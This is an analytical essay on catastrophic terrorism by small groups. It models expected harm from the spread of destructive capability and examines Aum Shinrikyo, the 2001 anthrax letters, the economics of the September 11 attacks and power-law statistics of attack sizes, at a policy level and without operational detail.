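# Catastrophic terrorism by small groups: cheap destructive power, expected harm, and the trade-off between security and privacy

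## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Catastrophic terrorism is terrorism that would kill far more people than the attacks of September 11, 2001, when hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Writers who use the term mostly mean at least tens of thousands of deaths. No terrorist has yet caused that many. The security analyst Daniel Benjamin points out in *Notes on the Future of Terrorism* (2006) that before 2001 even an attack that killed a hundred people was exceptionally rare. Terrorists stuck to methods they trusted, and a small act of violence was enough to win them a large audience.

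Since the late 1990s a number of scientists, officials and technologists have argued that this history is a poor guide to the future. They worry about small groups, meaning one person or a few dozen people acting without the resources of a state. If technology keeps getting cheaper and more powerful, such a group might one day kill on a scale that only governments have managed so far. Rare disasters would then account for most of the expected harm from terrorism, and governments would have a reason to spend much more money and intrude much further on privacy than past losses justify. Critics answer that the numbers behind the argument are guesses.

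### Early versions of the worry

*Catastrophic Terrorism* appeared in *Foreign Affairs* three years before September 11. Carter, Deutch and Zelikow (1998), two former Pentagon officials and a former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote that "technology is more accessible, and society is more vulnerable," and thought a successful attack could kill thousands or tens of thousands of people. An article in The New York Review of Books at the time criticised them for dramatising the threat much more than the defence secretary did.

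In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a reason the barrier might fall. The great weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, secret information or large-scale programmes. Joy expected genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to require little beyond knowledge, which would increase the number of people who could do harm. He coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for this danger. His second point was that some of these technologies could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once, so each person could also do more harm.

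Three years later the British astronomer royal, Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one irrational act or mistake would be enough to cause disaster. People who quote this image tend to omit his next point, that such an extreme might be too unstable ever to come about, like a very high house of cards, and that long before then millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Crispin Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of the book in which Rees set out the case at length, expected many readers to be sceptical because earlier prophecies of doom had not come true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later extended the idea in his "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future invention could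 make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would not survive without drastic changes in how the world polices itself.

### Four factors

These writers all start from the premise that technology raises leverage, or force multiplication, which is the harm an attack does relative to the people, money and skill put into it. They reason that as leverage rises, more people become able to do great harm, and if enough people are able to, a few will want to. Expected harm therefore rises as the ability spreads, whether or not anyone has used it yet.

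Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths, with no deaths otherwise, gives ten expected deaths, although ten deaths is not one of the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this "statistical expectation value" among the standard technical meanings of "risk". *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005), a study for the American research institute RAND, urged the US Department of Homeland Security to measure terrorism risk this way, as expected consequences per year.

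For attacks by small groups the sum breaks into four factors:

**expected deaths per year = capable population × willing fraction × chance of success × deaths per success**

The capable population is the number of people who could carry out an attack of a given size if they chose to. The willing fraction is the share of them who would try in a given year. The other two factors are the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average toll when it does. RAND described terrorism risk in a similar way in written testimony in 2008, saying that it exists only where an attacker has both capability and intent, the target is vulnerable, and the consequences are ones people care about.

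Suppose that 1,000 people are capable of an attack that would kill a million, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and that half of all attempts succeed. Multiplying the four numbers gives 500 expected deaths a year. If the number of capable people grew to a million and nothing else changed, the expected deaths would rise to 500,000 a year.

| | 1,000 capable people | 1,000,000 capable people |
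|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts per year | 0.001 | 1 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths per year | 500 | 500,000 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 0.05% | 39% |
| Chance of a century without a success | 95% | effectively zero |

Each capable person has a one-in-two-million chance of trying and succeeding in a given year. The chance that none of the million succeeds is therefore 0.9999995 raised to the power of one million, or about 61%, which leaves the 39% chance of at least one success.

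The physician John Sotos (2017) used a similar calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to try to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. If E entities each have the means to end a civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year, the chance that the civilisation survives y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y. The median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by E × P years. Sotos's P covers accidents and folly as well as malice, so it is broader than willingness times success.

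*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts numbers into the same equation and shows how much the result depends on the size of the capable population. With 180,000 capable people, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, the median survival time is 3.8 years. With 2,755 capable entities, a count based on the view that an attacker needs serious capital as well as knowledge, it is 251 years. Sotos had counted almost 180,000 people who had written five or more scientific papers in a broad area of genetics, but conceded that far fewer were doing the most relevant work. The one-in-a-million chance is an assumption in both cases, and the difference between the two results comes entirely from the decision about whom to count.

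### What the result assumes

There is little reason to expect the willing fraction to stay constant, as it did in the worked example, when the capable population grows a thousandfold. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive may be negatively correlated at present. People with the skill to do enormous harm have usually spent years acquiring it, and they have careers and a good deal to lose. If ability spreads because more people go through the same long training, the newcomers will probably resemble the old experts, and a constant fraction is a fair guess. If, as Amodei fears, it spreads because a tool does the skilled part for anyone who asks, training no longer filters who becomes capable, and the fraction could rise along with the population.

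The fraction could also fall. In the example, a drop from one in a million to one in a billion would cancel the thousandfold growth and bring expected deaths back to 500. Amodei calls this possibility the best objection to the worry, since people who commit impulsive violence may not want to take on a long, tedious project, and people with a grievance against someone in particular may not want an attack that cannot target that person. He still finds it "very flimsy protection" because motives change and some ideological groups have been patient. Both positions are plausible, but neither rests on a measurement of how willing newly capable people would be to attack.

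The 39% chance of at least one success in a given year depends on the assumption that actors succeed independently of one another. Suppose instead that successes come in clusters of five, because an initial success inspires four imitators within the year, while the long-run average remains one success every two years. Expected deaths are still 500,000 a year, but the chance that a given year contains any success falls to about 10%, and five million people die in a bad year. A government that cares about surviving its worst year, and not only about the average, therefore needs to know whether successes cluster.

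The example also assumes that defences do not improve. If better defences cut the chance of success from one in two to one in two thousand, expected deaths would again be 500 a year. Sotos doubts that defenders can count on this, because someone must invent a defence, manufacture it, distribute it and decide to use it in time, and a different form of attack may need a different defence. Still, defences may improve, because new technology can help defenders as well as attackers.

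If the number of people capable of a catastrophic attack grows steadily, the risk is higher than in the simple version of the argument. In Sotos's model, growth of 1% a year cuts the median survival time from 600 years to about 190.

### Reading a quiet record

In the world with 1,000 capable people, a successful attack happens on average once in 2,000 years. The figure of 500 deaths a year is an average over many centuries, and no single century would match it. About 95 centuries in 100 would pass without a death from this cause, and a century with one attack would average 10,000 deaths a year. By contrast, road deaths in a large country change little from year to year, so last year's count is a good estimate of the average. Real attacks also vary in size. If their sizes follow something like a power law, in which very large events are rare but common enough to make up much of the total,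 a few decades of data can badly understate the average.

In that world, a century would most likely pass without an attack, so the historical record would look the same as in a world where nobody was capable of one. If the number of capable people then grew a thousandfold, that record would describe conditions that no longer held. In *Strategic Terrorism* (2013), Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, compares government agencies to a car with "an enormous rearview mirror and just a tiny peephole facing forward". The comparison is fair, but being unable to foresee attacks does not justify predicting a catastrophe.

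The past does rule out some values for these quantities. In 2006 Benjamin guessed that perhaps 10,000 people had the full range of expertise for one class of very destructive attack, while hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, had some of the relevant training. If the example assumes a million capable people and keeps its other numbers, the expected number of successes over the twenty years since is ten, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. There have been none, so at least one of the inputs must have been far too high for that period. Either fewer people were capable, fewer of the capable were willing, most attempts fail, or attempts kill far fewer than a million people.

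The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling. If the yearly chance of a million-death attack had been constant at 14%, there would have been only about a one-in-twenty chance of going twenty years without one, so chances above that are hard to defend. A constant chance of 1% would produce twenty such years about 82% of the time, but would still mean 10,000 expected deaths a year, more than three times the toll of September 11. So the record excludes the most alarming figures but leaves a very wide range below them. It is even weaker evidence against the view that the capable population jumped last year, but anyone who holds that view needs direct evidence of the jump, such as a test of what newly capable people can actually do.

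Willis and colleagues recommend risk estimates that hold up across the range of uncertainty. Applied here, that would favour measures that look worthwhile under many plausible values of the four factors over those that look worthwhile only under one. Uncertainty of this kind also tempts people to pick a number and defend it. Rees put the chance of civilisation lasting the century at no better than 50:50, which The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* called "pretty much guesswork".

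### What a security measure can change

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected harm. Controls on dangerous materials and knowledge reduce the number of people capable of an attack, but they also take time and money from the many people with legitimate uses for them. Deterrence and help for people in crisis may lower the fraction of capable people who are willing to attack. Surveillance and policing mostly lower the chance of success, by uncovering plots before they are complete. Early warning and medical preparation reduce deaths when an attack succeeds, and they intrude on privacy least.

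The value of a security measure depends on the factors it doesn't change. Suppose a programme stops one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It saves an expected 50 lives a year if 1,000 people are capable of such attacks, and 50,000 if a million are. A government willing to spend $10 million per life saved should pay up to $500 million a year for the programme in the first case and up to $500 billion in the second. Much of the disagreement over security budgets is about the size of the threat, but the people involved seldom write down their estimates of it.

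The loss of privacy is harder to measure, and it also grows as more people become capable of an attack. If a million people are capable and one in a million will try this year, an agency that cannot tell in advance who is dangerous has to watch all million to find that one. If nearly everyone became capable, it would have to watch nearly everyone. Sotos leaves open whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring the yearly chance to zero. The legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum want the state to have more surveillance power, according to American University's *The Future of Violence book review*, but Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People* reports that they reject the idea that people must give up liberty for security. They have a point, since doing nothing also puts privacy at risk. Carter and colleagues warned in 1998 that after a catastrophic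 attack the United States might scale back civil liberties, watch its citizens more widely and detain suspects, all under the worst possible conditions for making such decisions.

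## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich group that killed far fewer than it intended

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. It also ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside any government, according to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Aum had money, scientists and several years to work, and its leader wanted to bring on the end of the world. Its two sarin attacks killed 22 people. Aum had nearly everything considered dangerous in the argument about cheap destructive power, so its record is about the closest thing to a test of that argument, though people have drawn opposite conclusions from it for twenty-five years.

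### The group and its attacks

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Bleek puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It controlled some two dozen properties there and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in 2026, says it had tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars. Aum recruited among Japan's brightest graduates. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had begun a doctorate in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The group spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

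With ten thousand members, Aum was not a small group, but only about a dozen people, all close to Asahara, personally carried out the murders and attacks. Ordinary members helped to staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for.

Asahara's aims changed over time. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only Aum would survive it, and finally that Aum should hasten it by attacking the public. Bleek thinks this last step was triggered by the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the group spent millions of dollars but won hardly any votes.

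By then its members had already killed people. A follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in 1988, and Asahara had the body secretly burned to avoid attention from the authorities. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the group the following year, members killed him. A few months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Each crime seems to have made the next easier, and it made leaving harder for anyone who had taken part.

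Between 1990 and 1993 Aum repeatedly released biological material that its members hoped would kill large numbers of people. As far as anyone knows, it harmed nobody, and the authorities did not notice the first attempts. Asahara came to believe that American officials had deliberately exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism so that groups like his would waste their time on it. Aum had also been working on chemical weapons, which gradually replaced the biological ones. In June 1994 members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, killing 8 people and injuring 140, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. They attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later.

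Death counts for the Tokyo attack differ because some victims died later. The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) reports a dozen deaths on the day and two afterwards. The Japanese agency gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, a figure based on how many victims received compensation. Jiji Press, in *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026), gives 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. The agency calls these mass casualties, which is fair if the injured are included. But the death toll was about 1/700 of 10,000, the minimum that could count as catastrophic terrorism.

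The police came close to the weapons programme twice without realising it. In 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the group was building a chemical weapons facility on the land. Members expected a raid and dismantled their equipment, and the biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building complained of a foul smell. Officers visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The fraud case delayed the programme by more than a year and a laboratory test might have exposed it, and neither required collecting data about the whole population.

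Japan has since kept to targeted methods. Under a law on organisations that have committed indiscriminate mass murder, the authorities monitor Aum's still-active successor groups. A public commission decides every three years whether to continue, and it renewed the monitoring for the seventh time in January 2021, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022).

### What former members told researchers

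For years outsiders knew little about Aum's biological weapons programme, and some of what they repeated was wrong. Leitenberg's *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (1999) treated the published accounts as a case study in the "serial propagation of misinformation". Japanese investigators had been more interested in the chemical weapons, because those had killed people, and had apparently never questioned key members in detail about the biological ones.

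Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who had long urged stronger defences against bioterrorism, led a project to fill the gap. Its report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton et al., 2011), draws on interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders, some of them on death row. Bleek, who took part in the early stages, gives a long account of the findings. This evidence has weaknesses, because people forget over fifteen years and condemned prisoners may have reasons to shade their stories. Researchers can no longer question those prisoners, since Japan executed Asahara and 12 other senior members in 2018.

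Aum killed people with chemical weapons, but its biological effort failed completely. Bleek calls the biological failure overdetermined, meaning that even if the group had solved whichever problem stopped it, several others probably would have stopped it.

Some of those problems came from a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job, usually beside someone who can already do it, and that written instructions leave out. A person can't learn to operate just by reading surgery textbooks, for example. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied one part of biology but needed practical experience in another. He also gave important jobs to members with no biological training.

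Marshall and Juelich returned to this point in *War on the Rocks* in November 2026. Vladimir Ovchinsky's *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and bioterrorism", 2026), a Russian account of their article, reports their view that a group doesn't simply have or lack expertise. Aum had some, but its own organisation stopped members from using it well. Secrecy cut them off from people who knew more. The hierarchy gave technical decisions to people who could not judge them, and internal rivalry led members to use projects before anyone had reliably checked them. Asahara's haste made things worse. When one piece of equipment would have taken two months to arrive, he ordered his followers to build their own, and it kept breaking down.

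Fantastical projects also distracted the group. Members were keen on the idea of mirrors several miles wide that would float in space, and several travelled to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames the group's difficulties on unchecked fantasy, constraints from its own ideology, and capricious leadership. Poor management therefore seems to have held back the chemical programme too, although that programme did kill people.

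### Many people watching, or many people dead

Before Aum, many specialists thought terrorists did not want to kill on a very large scale. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), Brian Jenkins, then a young analyst at RAND, argued that the nuclear threat from terrorists would not be widespread destruction. He thought they were attracted by the fear that the word "nuclear" arouses, which even a hoax could exploit. He concluded that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". His conclusion fitted the terrorism of the time. Judith Miller points out in *Catastrophe Update* that none of the leading groups of the 1970s, such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain, had killed in large numbers.

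If Jenkins was right, better weapons would matter much less than Joy and Rees feared. Terrorists would hold back for their own reasons, and the fraction willing to carry out a catastrophic attack would stay close to zero however many people became capable of one.

Aum did not fit Jenkins's maxim, because its leader wanted to bring about the apocalypse and had no need to keep an audience's sympathy. In its early biological attacks, the group tried to kill many people with nobody watching. *Terrorism's Evolution* reports that Bruce Hoffman, whom Jenkins had mentored at RAND, challenged the maxim almost twenty years after Jenkins coined it, and that Jenkins acknowledged in 1999 that terrorism had changed. In RAND's *The New Age of Terrorism*, Jenkins revised the maxim to say that many terrorists now "want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He thought that attacks had become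 so common that it took more deaths to make the news, and that religious fanaticism and ethnic hatred had displaced political programmes.

Jenkins did not entirely abandon the old view. He noted that some terrorists still did less damage than they could, that even committed jihadists argued over whom they might kill, and that some fears about terrorism had not come true. Many people went further than Jenkins. RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017) reports that the toll of the worst attacks grew tenfold every 10 to 15 years between 1970 and 2001, and that after September 11 many presumed it would keep growing, to tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths. The toll has not grown as they presumed. Aum showed that a group with scientists and a fortune could want mass death, which the maxim had seemed to rule out, but a single case is not enough to tell how common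 that wish is.

Aum also led American security agencies to expect and prepare for religious, apocalyptic terrorists armed with chemicals. Specialists still debate whether this led the agencies to underrate more conventional attacks in the years before 2001.

### How much one failure should count

In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), William Rosenau asked why the programme had failed, and concluded that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than officials and the press had suggested. Aum had plenty of money, motivation and dedicated staff, and the Japanese authorities mostly left it alone, so if it could not carry out such an attack, few other groups could. Sceptics still make a similar case. In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), Arnold and Mauroni complain that talk about unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios have taken over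 policy.

Rosenau also suggested that the groups keenest on such weapons seem to be cults, and that a paranoid, violent and fantasy-prone cult is poorly suited to careful science. This resembles Amodei's point that ability and motive may be negatively correlated among individuals.

Danzig and his colleagues found Aum's failure less reassuring. They compared the world's dealings with such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers turn out to be harmless, "but some chambers are loaded" (quoted in their publisher's announcement of the study, CNAS 2011). Marshall and Juelich also argue that the past failures of rich groups do not show that later ones will fail, particularly if AI systems can supply the expertise that Aum lacked.

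Much of this disagreement is about how badly run Aum was, as a calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. In the first, a biological attack is within reach, and a rich, well-run group would succeed 80% of the time. In the second, it is mostly out of reach, and such a group would succeed 5% of the time. Before Aum makes the first attempt, which fails, the forecast for a well-run group is the average of the two, about 43%.

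| | If Aum was well run | If Aum was badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Aum fails when an attack is within reach | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that Aum fails when an attack is mostly out of reach | 95% | 99% |
| Chance that an attack is within reach, given that Aum failed | 17% | 45% |
| New forecast for a rich, well-run group | 18% | 39% |

Aum's failure cuts the forecast by more than half if the group was well run, because a well-run group would be unlikely to fail if success were within reach. The forecast hardly changes if Aum was so badly run that it would probably have failed anyway. The interviews suggest that Aum was badly managed, so Danzig's team and Marshall and Juelich have the stronger argument on this question.

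Aum's many weaknesses may have had one cause, such as bad management, which can lower a group's odds at every obstacle. If so, the several obstacles Bleek identifies are not separate pieces of evidence that the task is hard, and they support Rosenau less than they seem to. Suppose an attempt must clear four obstacles and a group has an even chance at each. It succeeds about 6% of the time, and a lucky break that removes one obstacle raises that only to 12.5%. A better-managed group with an 80% chance at each of the four would succeed 41% of the time.

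Rosenau's argument about cults holds up better. A forecast for a well-run group is of little use if the groups that want mass death are seldom well run. In the example, another group managed as badly as Aum would have about a 9% chance, not 39%. Later history gives this some support. Al-Qaeda hoped to get a biological weapon quickly by recruiting a specialist, but according to Marshall and Juelich, the microbiologist it found complained of too little time, money and staff and was unwilling to do laboratory work himself. Bergen adds that the Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet its chemical weapons stayed crude. Both groups differed a good deal from Aum but, like Aum, failed to turn people and money into an effective programme.

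Even if each group has a low chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of groups that try. If ten groups each had a 9% chance, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 61%. The number of future attempts therefore matters as much as the difficulty of each one, and Aum's failure doesn't help us estimate that number. Hardly any groups have tried so far. Bleek counts Aum's programme as one of only two known private efforts of its kind, the other being the anthrax letters of 2001.

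Writing off a group because it has failed is also risky. Aum's biological attempts in 1993 failed, but within about a year its members killed eight people in Matsumoto. Repeated failure had not discouraged them, so Bleek treats failed attacks as possible warnings of later ones. Rosenau, though sceptical, thought that police and intelligence officers could use the case to work out the signs of such a programme.

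### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The letters included phrases such as "Death to America" and seemed at first to be the work of foreign terrorists. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to highly secure laboratories, was solely responsible.

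Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work and found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The case for a lone insider therefore depends heavily on the FBI's other evidence, such as its account of his behaviour and working hours. The committee took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

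The attack did far more harm than its death toll suggests. Decontaminating post offices and government buildings cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Bergen, the letters also seemed to show that terrorists were already using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States, and they shaped President Bush's view of the threat before the invasion of Iraq. Their influence is hard to gauge because the administration had other reasons to worry, including a meeting between Osama bin Laden and a Pakistani nuclear scientist.

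If the FBI was right about Ivins, one person with suitable training and access killed five people with a biological weapon, while Aum, with hundreds of millions of dollars, killed nobody with one. Money was evidently not the main obstacle. But Ivins is a poor example of dangerous technology spreading to ordinary people, because he built his skill over a career and got his access through a government employer. Checks on staff in a limited number of laboratories would address that danger and intrude far less than watching the public. The five deaths also don't show the most a trained insider could do, because nobody knows how many people the sender wanted to kill.

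Very few people trained in biology seem to want to kill anyone with a biological weapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

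A rough calculation shows that this reassurance is limited. If 10,000 people a year have earned such doctorates since 2001, they have lived a total of about three million years since graduating, and none has carried out a deadlier biological attack in the United States. If each had a yearly chance of doing so above one in a million, the probability of seeing no such attack would be less than 5%. With some 250,000 graduates, that upper limit still allows for a deadlier attack every four years on average, and it may not apply to people who gain the ability without the years of training.

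## September 11, 2001: what a small budget did, and whether the toll was an outlier

Nineteen men hijacked four airliners in the United States on September 11, 2001, according to CNN's *September 11 Terror Attacks Fast Facts*. They killed 2,977 people: 2,753 in New York, 184 at the Pentagon and 40 on the flight that crashed in Pennsylvania, by the count in the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *Institutional Backgrounder* (2021). *Introduction and Executive Summary*, by 9/11 Commission staff members Roth, Greenburg and Wille, estimates that the plot cost al-Qaeda $400,000 to $500,000. The attacks killed about 135 times as many people as Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks, for a fraction of the millions of dollars that Aum spent.

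### What the plot cost, and what it cost others

The plotters killed about 157 people for each hijacker, and one person for roughly every $150 they spent. The spending estimate leaves out the training camps in Afghanistan, as the 9/11 Commission noted, so it makes the plot look cheaper than it was. Al-Qaeda raised about $30 million a year and paid some $20 million of that to the Taliban, who sheltered the group. A group with half a million dollars but no refuge or camps might not have been able to carry out the same attack.

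The small budget made the plot hard to notice. The hijackers left a paper trail that linked them to one another, but they spent their money on flight training, rent, food and cars. Roth and colleagues concluded that the banking controls of the time, designed to catch drug traffickers and large frauds, could not have picked out such ordinary transactions. They also thought it essentially impossible to cut off al-Qaeda's money completely, though tracing the money had proved a good way to find the group's members.

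*Measuring the Effects of the September 11 Attack*, by Bram, Orr and Rapaport, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates the direct loss to the city at $33 billion to $36 billion, or at least $66,000 for every dollar the plotters spent. The estimate includes $21.6 billion for cleaning up and rebuilding, $7.8 billion for the lifetime earnings of the workers who died, and $3.6 billion to $6.4 billion for lost wages in the industries that suffered most. In November 2001 the Partnership for New York City's *Working Together to Accelerate New York's Recovery* forecast $83 billion of damage to the city's economy, but by the middle of 2002 the effects on employment and consumer confidence had largely passed.

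The American response cost far more than the damage. The Costs of War Project's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) puts US spending on the wars that followed at $8 trillion. About $5.8 trillion of a total of that size is money the military spent or requested over twenty years, and most of the rest is care and disability pay for veterans up to 2050, according to The Nation's *The Costs of 20 Years of War*. The Defense Department's own figure was $1.4 trillion, but that excluded veterans' benefits, long-term health care and reconstruction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD*.

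There is a good case for counting the response as part of the harm when measuring an attack's leverage, because terrorists usually want to provoke a reaction and the people of the country they attack pay for it. But a government chooses its response. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to treat even small chances of disaster as certainties, and another administration might have fought fewer wars. Some of the money spent at home and abroad may also have prevented attacks. So it would be wrong to blame the hijackers for all $8 trillion. But if even 1% of it was both unavoidable after the attacks and wasted, that is $80 billion, more than twice the direct loss in New York.

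Because the response was so large, a government can also reduce leverage by spending less on its reaction, even if it stops no attacks. The simple four-factor equation for expected deaths leaves this out because it counts only deaths.

### Have attacks been getting deadlier?

Terrorism databases record how many people an attack killed but seldom what it cost or how many people worked on it. Deaths per attack are therefore only a rough guide to leverage.

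Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to the middle of 2006, of which 9,101 had killed someone. They averaged the logarithm of the death toll over successive two-year windows, so that one very deadly attack would not dominate the result, and found that the average barely changed over the period. Severe attacks came about every 6.9 days between 1977 and 1997 and every 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006, a small change given how much the intervals varied. However, their threshold for a severe attack rose in the later years, so attacks of any given size could have become more common even if the rate of severe attacks stayed steady.

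Deadly terrorist attacks became more common, at least for a while. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, found that the number rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%, so the typical attack was no deadlier.

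This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that the toll of the worst attacks grew tenfold every 10 to 15 years between 1970 and 2001. Part of the explanation is that the record toll tends to rise as attacks accumulate, even if nothing else changes. With the curve that Clauset and his colleagues fitted to the data, ten times as many attacks would raise the typical record about fivefold. The growth RAND described was faster than that. Something else may have changed, or the faster growth may have been chance, but there are too few record-breaking attacks to tell which.

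No later attack has matched September 11 for leverage. The Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200 people, but thousands of attackers took part, so on average each killed less than one person. If cheap destructive power were spreading steadily among small groups, we would expect someone to have beaten the record in the twenty-five years since it was set. This is weak evidence against such a spread, since September 11 may have been an extreme event.

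### How surprising was it?

The attack in New York killed 2,749 people, according to the database Clauset and Woodard used. The next deadliest event in their data, a coordinated bombing in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. A gap that large makes September 11 look like an outlier, an event so unlike the others that a different process must have produced it. To test this, they used all the other attacks to estimate how likely it was that forty years of terrorism would include at least one that big.

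They started with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. Most of the remaining attacks killed only a few people and are little help in understanding the largest ones. They therefore looked for a cut-off above which a simple curve described the data well. Too low a cut-off would include attacks that follow a different pattern, and too high a cut-off would discard useful data. They fitted a curve for each possible cut-off, measured the largest gap between the curve and the real distribution, and chose the cut-off with the smallest gap. This was ten deaths, which left 994 attacks.

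A power law fitted to all deadly attacks with an exponent of 2.4 implies that 4% of them killed at least ten people, but 7.5% did. Using that curve would lower the estimated chance of another September 11 from about 32% to 18%.

Next they fitted three kinds of curve to the attacks above the cut-off: a power law, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and a stretched exponential. The last two eventually fall faster than any power law, but can resemble one over a wide range of death tolls. Standard tests could not establish which of the three was right, because the curves differ clearly only at the highest death tolls, where there are very few attacks to compare them with.

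Clauset and Woodard measured the uncertainty by resampling. They made a new list by drawing attacks at random from the real one, putting each attack back after drawing it, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They then fitted the curve to the new list and calculated the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 people or more. They repeated this 10,000 times for each kind of curve and averaged the results. The range that holds the middle 90% of the results shows how much the answer depends on which attacks happened to be on the list.

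| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cut-off fixed at ten | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, cut-off chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

All four estimates are well above 1%, the level below which they would have called the attack statistically unlikely, so they concluded that September 11 was not an outlier. When they used a database that defines terrorism more broadly, the estimate rose to 53%, with a range from 12% to 85%. This range supports the view that such an attack was not a freak event, but it is too wide to give much information about how likely the attack was.

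### A simplified version

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. For a power law with density exponent α and a cut-off of ten deaths, the chance that an attack above the cut-off kills at least x people is

**(x / 10)^−(α − 1)**

The density exponent, α, describes how common attacks of exactly a given size are. The chance that an attack exceeds that size falls more slowly as size increases, so the formula uses α − 1. With α = 2.4 and x = 3,000, the chance is 300^−1.4, or about 0.00034. A thousand attacks above the cut-off would include an average of 0.34 that large. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00034)^1,000, or about 29%.

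The same formula gives about a 6% chance that at least one of the thousand attacks kills 10,000 or more people, the lower limit for catastrophic terrorism, and about a 0.25% chance that at least one kills 100,000 or more. Attacks become about 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in the toll.

The estimated chance of an attack that kills 3,000 people is very sensitive to the exponent, which Clauset and Woodard put at 2.4, plus or minus 0.1. The chance is 18% if the exponent is 2.5 and 45% if it is 2.3.

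### When the average stops being useful

Power laws seem strange to anyone used to bell curves. Clauset and colleagues imagine a country where heights follow a power law but the average is about the same as for real Americans. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, so the average would describe hardly anybody.

Some power laws have no finite average. The average is the sum of each possible toll multiplied by its probability. Under a power law, tolls near x contribute an amount proportional to x × x^−α. These contributions shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite only if α is above 2; otherwise, larger and larger tolls keep adding to it without limit. The variance, which measures how widely tolls spread around the average, involves x² instead of x and is finite only if α is above 3.

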